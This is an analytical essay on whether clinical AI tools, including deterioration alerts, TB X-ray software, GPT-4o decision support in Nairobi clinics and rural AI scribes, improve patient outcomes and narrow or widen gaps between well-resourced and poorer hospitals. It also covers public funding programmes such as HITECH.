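The most encouraging results come from alerts that warn staff when a patient on an ordinary ward is getting worse. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) describes a study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals. Two are large academic hospitals, six are community teaching hospitals and three are non-teaching community hospitals. They used Epic's deterioration index, which updates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. When a patient reached the highest risk level, the software notified the rapid response team, staff who go to the bedside of a patient in danger. After the rollout, the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%.

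After adjusting for differences in risk, the researchers estimated that the odds of death fell by 18%. The raw death rates give a reduction of 24%, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement came from a change in the mix of patients. With a starting death rate of 23.1%, an 18% reduction in the odds lowers the rate to about 19.8%, which means roughly one death in seven was avoided.

The study compared patients before and after the rollout, so anything else that changed at the time could have contributed. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the health system began validating the tool in February 2023 and did not expect to finish moving its hospitals to Epic until October 2024. The choice of patients may also matter. If the researchers identified high-risk patients by their scores, as the alert does, more frequent checks of vital signs could have brought less seriously ill patients into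 the group. That would have lowered the group's death rate without saving anyone, as better sepsis screening may have done at Augusta Health.

There is good evidence that staff behaved differently, though. The response team was called in 37.5% of high-risk patients' stays, up from 25.3%, without a rise in transfers to intensive care. RWJBarnabas Health, which runs the hospitals, attributes the lower mortality to staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the EHR and automatic calls to the response team together. The study is therefore evidence for the whole programme, and a hospital that switched on the same index without a response team could not expect the same result.

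*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used a stronger design to test alerts from the same Epic index on four wards of one academic hospital. Its regression discontinuity design compares patients whose scores were just above the alert's cut-off with those just below it. If the cut-off is 60, a patient who scores 61 is about as ill as one who scores 59, but only the first triggers an alert. A sudden difference in outcomes at the cut-off is therefore probably due to the alert. The study's main outcome was emergency calls, intensive care transfers and similar escalations, so it can't show whether the alert prevents deaths.

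The need for a response team to act on AI alerts could widen the gap between hospitals. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such a team costs a medium-sized US hospital more than $1 million over five years. In Japan, 20% of large hospitals have one, compared with 2% of small ones. If alerts worked only with a response team, patients at small hospitals would gain little from them.

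Kim's team studied three secondary hospitals (mid-level hospitals below the large referral centres) in South Korea that had no response team and hired no extra staff. The hospitals installed DeepCARS, which uses four routine vital signs to estimate the chance that a ward patient's heart will stop within 24 hours. Scores of 90 or more alerted nurses and doctors, who decided how to respond. The researchers compared 70,933 admissions before installation with 93,828 afterwards. After adjustment, cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21% and deaths in hospital by 15%. Patients in the later period were slightly older and more seriously ill, so healthier patients do not explain the improvement.

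The hospitals installed the tool at different times, which can help separate its effect from general trends. But the study had hospitals with and without the tool at the same time only from 2023 to February 2024, and the main analysis did not adjust for calendar year. Around the end of that period, most trainee doctors at South Korea's large teaching hospitals walked out, and many of those hospitals' patients went to secondary hospitals. When Kim and colleagues compared only patients from the same hospital and the same year, the reduction in deaths persisted, but the reduction in arrests was no longer statistically significant.

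The reduction in cardiac arrests looks fragile in other ways too. Among patients with sepsis, Kim and colleagues report 29% fewer arrests, with a 95% interval from 7% to 46% fewer. This group had only 107 arrests, and a standard formula for that number gives a much wider interval, from 51% fewer to 4% more. The figures on brain damage cover 210 arrests, which seem to be all those on the wards. If so, arrests that left the patient dead or severely impaired were about as common after installation as before, at roughly 0.9 per 1,000 admissions, and the whole decline was in arrests from which patients recovered well.

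It is also unclear how the tool would have prevented deaths, because staff did not start critical care or stronger antibiotics significantly sooner after an alert. Four of the nine researchers work for VUNO, the company that makes DeepCARS. The study makes it plausible that an alert can help in a hospital without a response team, but I would not be surprised if a randomised trial found a smaller effect.

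Accurate software can also fail to improve patients' health. Kim and colleagues mention a large randomised trial in which a model with an AUROC above 0.85 did not improve outcomes. The English trial of X-ray prioritisation has the strongest design of those described here because it randomised the days on which the software reordered the queue. Woznitza and colleagues analysed 93,326 X-rays and found no significant difference in the time to referral or treatment, or in how advanced the cancers were at diagnosis. The result for CT scans is firm, since the 95% interval rules out an improvement of more than about 7%. The result for diagnosis is less certain because only 558 patients had lung cancer, and diagnosis could have come up to 17% sooner or 16% later with prioritisation.

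Reports came 13 hours sooner, but Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* explains that the main delays came afterwards, in telling the patient, booking the CT scan and finding a clinic slot. Patients on the fast track still waited a median of six or seven days for a CT scan, against a national target of three. Quicker reports might help patients at hospitals with same-day CT slots, but those hospitals would already be well equipped.

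The software might be more useful for reading X-rays than for reordering them. In 53 patients with cancer, it flagged an X-ray on which the radiologist had reported nothing abnormal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both the software and the radiologist had found something. Some might have been diagnosed earlier if someone had followed up the software's finding, though cancers that radiologists miss may also be harder to confirm. But the software and the radiologist disagreed on 30% of X-rays, and expert reviewers found something that needed action in about a quarter of those. A hospital would have to re-read about four X-rays for each such finding, which is hard if it already has too few radiologists.

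### Distance and national comparisons

Patients whose nearest hospital lacks AI can also travel to one that has it, so access depends on travel. Johnson (2026) combined a 2024 hospital survey with health data for all 3,143 US counties in *The great equalizer?*, a Drexel University dissertation. About 71% of Americans lived within 30 minutes of a hospital with AI, and nearly 100 million lived farther away. The worst-served tenth of the population had to travel about 61 miles to reach one, compared with 11 miles to any hospital. In an emergency such as sepsis, few patients could make the longer journey in time, so most would depend on the tools at their local hospital.

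Johnson also estimated that counties whose hospitals used AI to automate routine tasks lost 933 fewer years of life to early death, a measure usually given per 100,000 people. He combined two statistical models, one predicting which counties have AI and the other predicting early death. This method gives the right answer if either model is right, but only when the data include every important difference between the counties. Hospitals with AI tend to have more money and to be in places with other advantages, and no dataset records all of these.

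The size of the estimate is a reason to doubt it. It amounts to more than a tenth of all the years of life that Americans lose to early death, and many of those deaths are from causes such as overdoses and car crashes, which office software can do little to prevent. The timing is also a problem, because county figures for early death pool several past years, so many of the deaths probably happened before the hospitals had the AI they reported in 2024. After adjustment for the number of tests, the estimate narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

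Other national comparisons contradict one another. *AI Implementation in U.S. Healthcare and Its Association With Elder Mortality* found fewer deaths among older people and fewer readmissions in counties with more hospital AI, but also more septic shock and more high-risk opioid prescribing. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a study of 70 federal quality measures in which hospitals with AI had better trends for pneumonia deaths but worse ones for readmissions and sepsis treatment. With 70 measures, three or four would look significant by chance. Better detection may also explain some differences, because a hospital that screens every patient for sepsis will record more cases of septic shock. None of these comparisons can show that AI made patients healthier or sicker.

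### Whether early adopters pull further ahead

In 1971 Julian Tudor Hart, a family doctor in Wales, proposed the "inverse care law", which states that good medical care tends to be least available where people need it most. In 1995 the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan offered an explanation for why such gaps persist as medicine changes. Their fundamental cause theory holds that money, knowledge and social connections help people protect their health by whatever means exist at the time, so people with these resources benefit first when a new treatment arrives. In *I Hope You Are Doing Well*, Amirfar (2026), a doctor at a community hospital, fears that AI will follow this pattern and deepen the divide between well-resourced health systems and safety-net hospitals.

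The evidence mostly suggests that AI is less common in hospitals that have fewer resources or serve deprived areas. *AI Adoption in US Cancer Centers* cites several studies in which hospitals serving the most deprived neighbourhoods were less likely to use AI. Iversen (2026), in *Hospital resources, not patient factors, drive stroke AI adoption*, reports that use of software that detects blocked arteries in stroke patients depended largely on hospitals' resources and infrastructure, not on patients' characteristics. AI scribes are a partial exception, since hospitals with many low-income patients were slightly more likely to use them.

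The inverse care law concerns good care, so an early lead in AI gives patients an advantage only where the AI works. The lead may also be temporary. The epidemiologist Cesar Victora and colleagues argued in 2000, mainly from data on child health in Brazil, that a new health measure widens gaps at first and narrows them later, once richer groups have little left to gain. The worked example follows this pattern. If uptake eventually reached 90% in group A and 80% in group B, the gap in deaths would be 1.9 points, slightly smaller than before AI. With equal benefits, AI widens the original gap only while group B's uptake is below five-sixths of group A's. Uptake of predictive AI in US critical access hospitals was well below that level in 2024. New tools could also keep restarting the process before poorer hospitals catch up with the old ones.

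### Whether late adopters avoid bad tools

Hospitals that adopt a tool late can avoid faults that earlier users discover. Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026), in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, give the example of computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The FDA approved it in 1998, and it spread after Medicare began paying for it in 2001. Large studies later found that it did not make diagnoses more accurate, so patients at clinics that could not afford it were not diagnosed less accurately for lack of it. Similarly, a hospital whose first sepsis model was version 2 of Epic's avoided the many false alarms and missed cases of version 1.

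These examples show that delay can protect patients, but a hospital has to know when to stop waiting. Most published tests come from large hospitals, so a small one may wait for years without learning whether a tool would work on its own wards. Patients also lose more from delay as tools improve. If uptake in the worked example stays at 80% and 50% while the benefit rises from 10% to 30%, the gap in deaths grows from 2.2 to 2.6 points.

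Fooken and colleagues reach a related conclusion using a theoretical model in which doctors support AI that saves them time but oppose it once it replaces work they are paid for. If doctors can influence how widely insurers cover the tool, too few patients get it, and each improvement to the tool increases the value lost by the next patient who goes without it. This suggests that a better tool will not necessarily spread faster. However, the model concerns payment and lobbying, not differences between rich and poor hospitals, and it has not been tested against data on adoption.

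### Whether AI helps most where specialists are scarce

A more hopeful view is that AI will help most in places with few doctors, because the alternative there is no care or very poor care. *Bridging healthcare gaps* (Strika, Petkovic and colleagues, 2024) reviews AI's promise for "medical deserts", areas with too few health workers, and concludes that more research is needed. The World Economic Forum's *How AI can help bridge healthcare gaps worldwide* (2026) makes a similar case for AI in crowded clinics in Africa, but warns that unfair access could reinforce inequities.

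Eye screening is the best example so far. In Thailand and India, software graded readable photographs about as well as specialists did, in places where patients might otherwise not have been examined. Fooken and colleagues add that such screening takes little paid work from eye doctors if it mainly reaches people who would have gone unscreened, so doctors have less reason to oppose it.

However, diagnosis is only one step in care. Suppose a district finds 50 people a year with an eye disease that needs laser treatment, and has the staff to treat 40. If software raises the number found to 100, the district still treats 40, and the software improves health only by helping staff choose the most urgent cases. A second treatment room might save more people's sight. A similar limit affected the English X-ray trial, in a much richer health system.

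The Korean study comes closest to direct evidence for hospitals, but it can't show that AI helps poorer hospitals more than richer ones. A proper test would measure one tool's effect on similar patients in both kinds of hospital. Comparing the Korean and New Jersey reductions in deaths is not such a test, because the tools were different and the Korean figure covers nearly all ward patients, while the New Jersey figure covers only high-risk patients.

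### Whether to hold useful tools back

If AI widens a gap, one response would be to keep it out of well-resourced hospitals until others can have it. In the worked example, removing the tool from both groups would bring the gap back from 2.2 to 2.0 points, but eight more patients per 1,000 would die in group A and six more in group B. Removing it only from group A would narrow the gap further, to 1.4 points, but would save nobody in group B. Philosophers who raise the levelling-down objection, a name associated with Derek Parfit, question what could be good about a more equal outcome that is worse for some people and better for no one.

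The objection is convincing for a tool that works and does no harm to patients elsewhere. It does not justify keeping a tool like the X-ray queue software, which had no detectable benefit. It would also fail if well-resourced hospitals used AI to draw nurses or well-insured patients away from neighbouring hospitals. In the example, group B would be worse off than before AI if such losses raised its underlying death rate from 12% to more than about 12.6%. This is possible, but none of the studies above measured it.

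A government can also favour poorer hospitals by expanding a tool to them first, instead of holding it back from richer ones. Suppose the two groups are the same size and there is enough money to extend the tool to another 10% of patients in one of them. This would prevent 1 death per 1,000 patients in group A or 1.2 in group B, so starting with group B would save more lives and narrow the gap.

The choice is harder if the tool is only half as effective in group B, because extending it there would prevent 0.6 deaths per 1,000. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for worse-off people, might still choose group B, but they would have to value each life saved there at least 1.67 times as much as one in group A. In that case, it may be better to spend the money on fixing whatever makes the tool less effective in group B, such as a laboratory that closes at night.

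## AI for hospitals with little digital infrastructure

Some AI tools need neither an advanced EHR nor a radiology department. They take input from a camera, a microphone, a portable X-ray machine or a clinician's typing, so a hospital could use them while it still keeps paper charts or closes its laboratory at night. The eye-screening software in Thailand was an early example. It didn't depend on stored records, but poor light and slow internet connections still hindered its use.

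| Tool | Can work without | Still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis software with a portable X-ray machine | Radiologist, PACS, EHR | Digital detector, power, trained operator, laboratory test to confirm results |
| Language model that advises clinicians | Connected laboratory and imaging systems | Typed notes, a device for each clinician, fast internet |
| Ambient scribe | Structured patient data | Phone or tablet, clear sound, a language the software handles, somewhere to keep the notes |

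### Reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis (TB) is a bacterial infection that usually affects the lungs, spreads through the air, and is curable with drugs. Radiologists are often scarce where TB is common. A health worker can now take chest X-rays in a village hall with a battery-powered digital machine, and computer-aided detection software scores each image for signs of TB. Some of this software runs on a laptop without an internet connection.

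The World Health Organization (WHO) TB screening guideline covers this software, which WHO first recommended in 2021. Programmes could use it instead of a human reader to interpret chest X-rays from people aged 15 and over, whether they were screening people who had not sought care or triaging people with symptoms. The recommendation was conditional because the certainty of the evidence was low. WHO's list of recommended screening tests includes chest X-rays with or without the software, rapid molecular tests and, for people with HIV, a blood test for inflammation. A positive X-ray shows only that a person may have TB, so a laboratory test has to confirm it.

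A 2021 evaluation led by Zhi Zhen Qin compared five products on X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five outperformed the local radiologists who read the same images. With the cut-off set to catch 90% of TB cases, the two best products had specificities of 74% and 73%, just above WHO's 70% minimum for such a test. One of the two was an earlier version of qXR, the software in the English X-ray trial. All five did worse among older people and people with a history of TB, whose lungs may be scarred.

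The number of confirmatory tests depends on who gets an X-ray. The table applies a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 74% to a village where 1% of people have TB and to a clinic for people with coughs where 10% do. The figures for the higher cut-off, a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 88%, are assumptions.

| For every 1,000 people X-rayed | Village | Village, higher cut-off | Clinic |
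|---|---|---|---|
| People with TB | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| TB cases flagged | 9 | 7 | 90 |
| People flagged without TB | 257 | 119 | 234 |
| Confirmatory tests | 266 | 126 | 324 |
| Tests per case found | 30 | 18 | 4 |

A village programme with only 130 tests would have to use the higher cut-off and miss two more cases, while the clinic finds a case with every fourth test. The manufacturer's default cut-off can't suit both places. A new software version or a different X-ray machine can also shift scores, so a programme needs to check its cut-off on local patients, including some the software doesn't flag. In the village, collecting 300 confirmed cases would take about 30,000 X-rays, so it makes more sense for a regional or national programme to set cut-offs for each type of site than for each hospital to find its own.

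Cheaper confirmation would allow a lower cut-off. WHO's *Near point-of-care tests, tongue swabs, and sputum pooling for TB recommended* contains the organisation's first recommendations for molecular tests that can run close to the patient and for tongue swabs, which are easier to collect than sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs). WHO also recommends pooling, in which a laboratory mixes several people's sputum and tests each sample separately only if the mixture is positive. If pooling missed no cases, pools of four would cut the village's 266 tests to about 100. Pooling would save the clinic almost no tests, because most of its pools would contain a case.

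WHO (2025) counts portable X-ray machines and software that reads the images among the significant advances in TB screening since 2014. But in the same notice, it lists the need for cheap and highly accurate tools first among the remaining obstacles.

### A language model in Nairobi clinics

The largest tests of language models in a poorer setting come from Penda Health, a network of 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see most of its patients. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the network's tool, AI Consult, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Each time the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one is a warning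 that the clinician must read before continuing but can overrule.

Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the notes.

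The software alone made little difference in the first month. Clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer serious warnings unresolved than clinicians without it, for whom the system logged warnings but did not show them. The tool's effect grew after Penda appointed a champion at each clinic, coached staff individually and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. A clinic with nobody to do this work might gain much less from the same software.

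*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and more rigorous test of the effect on patients' health, a randomised trial at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025, again with GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians did not.

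After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the mix of clinics was uneven, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% of the others. The tool's effect might range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

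The notes did improve again. Expert reviewers judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate more often when clinicians had the tool. They rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings as safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases and partly followed it in 57%, so the tool may have helped less than it could have.

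Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinical officer credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. A two-week follow-up may not capture the value of such a diagnosis. But a trial's results have to cover every patient, including those for whom the advice changed nothing.

### Why better notes may not mean better care

A study in Kano, Nigeria, suggests one reason for the gap between Penda's notes and its patients' outcomes. For Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, community health workers at two private clinics examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the worker's original and revised plans without being told which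 was which. (A software error spoiled the random order of the plans at first, so the ratings cover only the later patients.)

The health workers liked the tool and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the tool reduced this by about one percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell slightly, from 38% to 36%, but useless laboratory tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. The revised plans added 27 tests for anaemia, only one of which was positive.

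Three academic doctors read the records of 59 selected patients they had not met and found errors about 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans. The doctors who had treated these patients found errors only 4 points less often, a drop that could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The academics may have been right about the long-term risks, or the treating doctors may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep up the extra treatment. In either case, reviewers who see only notes may overestimate a tool that is good at improving notes, and Penda's error figures came from reviewers of this kind.

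The Kano study also tested the common claim that health workers will filter out a model's bad advice. Of the changes the model recommended, 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the doctor's and 35% would have moved it further away. Among the changes that workers adopted, the figures were 58% and 35%, so they filtered barely better than chance. The doctor's plan is an imperfect standard, but the workers had less training than the doctors and had reason to want help.

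Studies that use written cases show more promising results. In Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* randomised 60 doctors trained in language models, of whom 58 finished. Those who could consult a model scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. But the written cases already contained the important facts. A health worker in a busy clinic has to decide what to ask and examine, and the model can't use a symptom that nobody recorded.

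### Old trials and newer models

LUMS, the Lahore university that ran the Pakistani trial, says the trial used GPT-4o, the same model Penda used. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and has since released several generations of stronger models. Penda chose not to use slower reasoning models because clinicians needed an answer within seconds, but it built AI Consult so that another model could replace GPT-4o without retraining.

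Researchers have already moved on to newer models. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared Kenyan clinicians with five models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which is still the latest. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a newer trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, uses ChatGPT-5.1 and tests whether colour-coded confidence signals make doctors less likely to accept the model's wrong answers.

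The older trials are therefore a poor guide to the advice a clinic could get today. A stronger model would probably make fewer of the unhelpful recommendations made in Kano, but that alone would not lead clinicians to act on good warnings or fill in missing facts about the patient. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the Kano model the doctor's description of each patient instead of the health worker's, its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the doctor's.

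### Scribes in a 25-bed hospital

Ambient scribes suit small hospitals because their main input is a conversation, so staff don't have to match laboratory codes or collect thousands of past cases before the software can draft a note. Any benefit also matters more where there are few doctors, since one resignation can close a service. Even so, only 24% of US critical access hospitals used any generative AI through their EHR in 2024.

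Central Montana Medical Center, a critical access hospital with 25 beds, serves about 7,000 people. The American Hospital Association's *Rural Hospitals and the AI Advantage* (2026) describes how the hospital started with an AI scribe as its only clinical AI. The doctor asks the patient's permission and places a mobile device in the room. Chief executive Cody Langbehn said training took less than half an hour. The hospital got regional support at a price it could afford, though the account gives no figure. Doctors who liked the scribe persuaded sceptical colleagues to try it.

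Langbehn says that clinicians report saving two hours a day and that some would leave if the hospital took the scribe away. This is a chief executive's testimony in a trade association's report sponsored by Homeward Health, which sells AI-supported billing services to rural hospitals. The hospital published no measurements. In research cited in the same report, clinicians with scribes spent 15–20% less time writing notes than similar colleagues. At that rate, a doctor would need to spend at least ten hours a day on notes to save two. The scribe may well have helped, but two hours is unlikely to be a typical saving.

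The case is good evidence that a very small hospital can install an AI scribe without a large IT project. It is weaker evidence that a hospital using paper records could do the same, because Central Montana already had an EHR, intensive care and advanced imaging.

### Power, language, cost and follow-up

Many hospitals lack what even these simpler tools require. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 health workers at eight institutions. A nurse at a public hospital in Irbid said that some wards still wrote on paper, that not every nursing station had a computer, and that bringing in AI would be "like building the roof before the walls". Staff at public hospitals also described unreliable internet and too little IT support, while those at private hospitals had working EHRs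 and managers keen to try new tools. If AI spreads first through private hospitals, patients with higher incomes will get it first.

Rabiu, Zubair and colleagues (2026), in *Prepared or Unprepared*, found similar obstacles in a survey of 761 health workers across Nigeria. Respondents most often cited a lack of training (85%), followed by poor infrastructure such as power and equipment (71%) and the cost of AI tools (61%). Fewer cited unreliable internet (46%). But the researchers recruited mainly through professional networks and social media, and nearly half of the respondents worked in tertiary hospitals. Staff at small rural clinics with no internet connection were unlikely to see the questionnaire, so the true figures may be worse. In the South West, 71% of respondents felt ready to use AI, compared with 53% in the North East.

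A slow connection can make a tool useless even if the connection never drops. When AI Consult spread to more of Penda's clinicians, responses slowed so much that the advice came too late, and engineers had to rewrite the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. Some clinicians also usually typed their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy. Penda had to persuade them to type during the visit, which would be impossible on a ward where several nurses share one computer.

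Language is a fairly small obstacle for written questions. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams et al., 2026) collected 5,609 questions from community health workers in Rwanda and compared answers from five models with those of local clinicians. According to a summary by CHW Central (2026), the models generally gave better answers at far lower cost and did only slightly worse in the local language. Speech is harder because an AI scribe must also handle accents, noise and people who switch languages mid-sentence. Local practice matters too. A pharmacist in the Jordanian study pointed out that many patients take herbal remedies without mentioning them, so software can't warn of interactions with their medicines.

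The model itself can be very cheap. GPT-4o cost Penda about $0.04 per patient in the trial, which is roughly $15,000 a year at 1,000 visits a day. At that rate, a clinic with 30 patients a day would pay just over a dollar a day. The yearly cost of the Spanish sepsis score, by contrast, would be a heavy burden for a small hospital. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 per patient lower with the tool, though this comparison was not planned in advance. The $0.04 excludes the EHR, computers, internet service, technical support and coaching, which probably cost far more. Scribe vendors usually charge a subscription for each clinician, which is easier for a small hospital to afford than a large fixed fee, but the hospital must keep paying for as long as it uses the tool.

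Finally, a positive result helps only if the patient can get care. Someone whose X-ray suggests TB needs a confirmatory test and then months of drugs, and a programme that can't supply both will worry people without helping them. The infant in Nairobi needed a specialist and may need surgery. In Kano, the health workers said they would ordinarily refer 77% of the study's patients to a doctor. A referral does little good where the nearest doctor is a day's journey away.

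### Whether hospitals can skip the EHR stage

The American Hospital Association argues in a report that rural hospitals have a unique opportunity to "leapfrog" into using AI because old computer systems don't hold them back. The report's summary page, *Creating Opportunities for Rural Hospitals to Stabilize Operations and Extend Care*, says only that they "may be able to" do so. The usual example of leapfrogging is the mobile phone, which spread in many countries that had never built a full landline network.

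Hospitals with little digital infrastructure can adopt AI tools that need only a new image, much as people can adopt mobile phones without ever having had a landline. TB software can score an X-ray without a digital image archive (PACS) or the patient's old records, so a clinic can go straight to digital X-rays without first using film, and do without a radiologist for this one task. The comparison works badly for tools that depend on a patient's history. A sepsis score can't run on paper charts, and an AI scribe's note is of limited use if the next doctor can't find it.

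The association's cases don't show a hospital skipping the EHR. Central Montana's scribe writes into an EHR. The other case is Sanford Health, the largest rural health system in the United States, which launched a $350 million virtual care programme in 2021. The report also says that rural hospitals have spent the past decade adding basic digital functions, and that this prepared them for AI. Its claim is more convincing if it means a hospital with a modest EHR can add a scribe without replacing all its systems.

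Penda, sometimes cited as an example of AI in a setting with few resources, had used an EHR since 2017. In 2019 and 2020 it added simple rule-based reminders, without AI. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines rose within a year from a national baseline of 40% to more than 90%. The reminders can't explain all of that difference, because Penda was improving care in other ways at the time and the baseline was not its own. Still, a hospital that skipped this stage to get a language model sooner might give up the larger benefit. The EHR also let Penda run AI Consult silently, count ignored warnings and compare clinicians with and without the tool. A hospital that keeps paper records would struggle to find out whether its tool worked.

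A hospital may be able to shorten the move from paper to electronic records by using smartphones. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* describes a Rwandan field study in which health workers use an electronic health record (EHR) on a smartphone. The phone records the consultation, software turns it into text, and a language model suggests a diagnosis, a treatment plan and whether to refer the patient. The health worker gets the record and the advice on one device, without a desktop computer at every station. For a ward that still writes on paper, a basic phone-based record looks like a better first purchase than an AI tool with nowhere to store its results.

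## Public funding and rules for closing the gap

The nearest precedent for a public programme to spread clinical AI is the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009, through which the United States paid hospitals nationwide to adopt electronic records. KGOU's *AI use is growing in healthcare* puts the incentive payments at $27 billion, with billions more for training workers and helping hospitals and practices set up the systems.

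### What HITECH paid for

A hospital qualified by using a certified EHR for specified tasks, such as ordering medicines electronically. To calculate the payment, Medicare started with $2 million, added $200 for each discharge from the 1,150th to the 23,000th in a year, and multiplied the total by roughly its own share of the hospital's inpatient care. It paid the full amount in the first year, then 75%, 50% and 25% in the next three. A hospital with 5,000 discharges and a Medicare share of half would have received about $1.4 million in the first year and $3.5 million in all. From fiscal year 2015, Medicare cut its payments to hospitals that still didn't qualify.

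Medicare paid critical access hospitals under a different formula, based on what they spent. It covered its usual share of the EHR's cost plus 20 percentage points. If Medicare's usual share was half, a hospital that bought a $1 million system got $700,000 back. The hospital had to spend the money first and find the other $300,000 itself or through a similar Medicaid program.

The payments worked well for basic adoption. In federal surveys, the share of hospitals with at least a basic EHR rose from 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, so in a 2017 study Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared eligible hospitals with ineligible types, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. After the payments began, annual growth in adoption rose from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points among eligible hospitals and from 0.1 to 3.3 points among the others. This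 suggests that the law added about 8 points a year, though psychiatric hospitals are an imperfect comparison for general ones.

HITECH did less for advanced functions. Another study led by Adler-Milstein found that in 2015 critical access hospitals were less likely than others to have most of the EHR functions for measuring the quality of care or involving patients. The rural gap in comprehensive EHRs was widest in 2016, just as the Medicare payments were ending. This is probably because HITECH paid hospitals to buy an EHR and complete a fixed list of tasks. Turning stored data into quality reports or a working risk score also takes analysts, whose yearly salaries are hardest for small hospitals to afford.

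Brian Whitacre, an economist at Oklahoma State University, told KGOU that rural hospitals need a "HITECH 2.0" to help them adopt and evaluate AI. The comparison with HITECH is imperfect because not every hospital needs a sepsis score, whereas all of them need patient records. Whitacre says he next wants to find out whether AI improves rural hospitals' finances or their patients' health. Until that is known, subsidizing AI purchases could spread tools that do no good. Funding for evaluation is easier to defend because it would help answer that question and pay for the kind of staff that HITECH left hospitals to fund themselves.

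### The Rural Health Transformation Program

In 2025 Congress created a larger fund for rural healthcare, the Rural Health Transformation Program, which will give states up to $50 billion over five years. AI is one of many permitted uses. By law, half of the money is split equally among the states. CMS divides the rest according to how rural each state is and how strong its plans are. First-year awards range from $147 million for New Jersey to $281 million for Texas, according to *Rural Health Transformation Program*, a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

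The equal shares favour states with few rural residents. Texas had about 4.7 million rural residents at the 2020 census and New Jersey had fewer than 600,000, so Texas got about $60 for each and New Jersey about $250.

The law lists AI among the technologies for which states may fund training and technical help. *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (Zionts and Tahir, 2026) reports that many state health leaders are using part of their award to expand AI in rural healthcare. It is hard to say how much, because states don't have to publish the progress reports they must send to the federal government (Zionts, 2026, *$50B Rural Health Transformation Program Needs More Transparency, Groups Say*).

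Even a small part of the fund could remove the price barrier. If states spent 2% of the first year's $10 billion on AI for the country's roughly 1,400 critical access hospitals, each would get about $140,000, not far from the yearly cost of the Spanish sepsis score. But the fund lasts only five years, and the yearly cost would continue after that. The federal funding notice also bars states from spending more than 5% of their award on replacing existing certified EHRs. That cap stops EHR vendors from absorbing most of the money, but a hospital with a weak EHR may find it easier to get an AI tool than the better EHR the tool needs.

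One objection to spending the money on AI is that several reports, cited by Zionts and Tahir, found little evidence that it improves access to care or patients' health in rural areas. Brown and Davis's search of the research is consistent with those reports. The case that AI saves staff time is somewhat better. Phillip Mues, who oversees technology at a rural hospital in Valentine, Nebraska, told Zionts and Tahir that it was already saving clinicians time and reducing burnout. Some residents of Hot Springs, South Dakota, were sceptical, and one worried about AI making mistakes, though interviews in one small city aren't enough to tell how common that view is.

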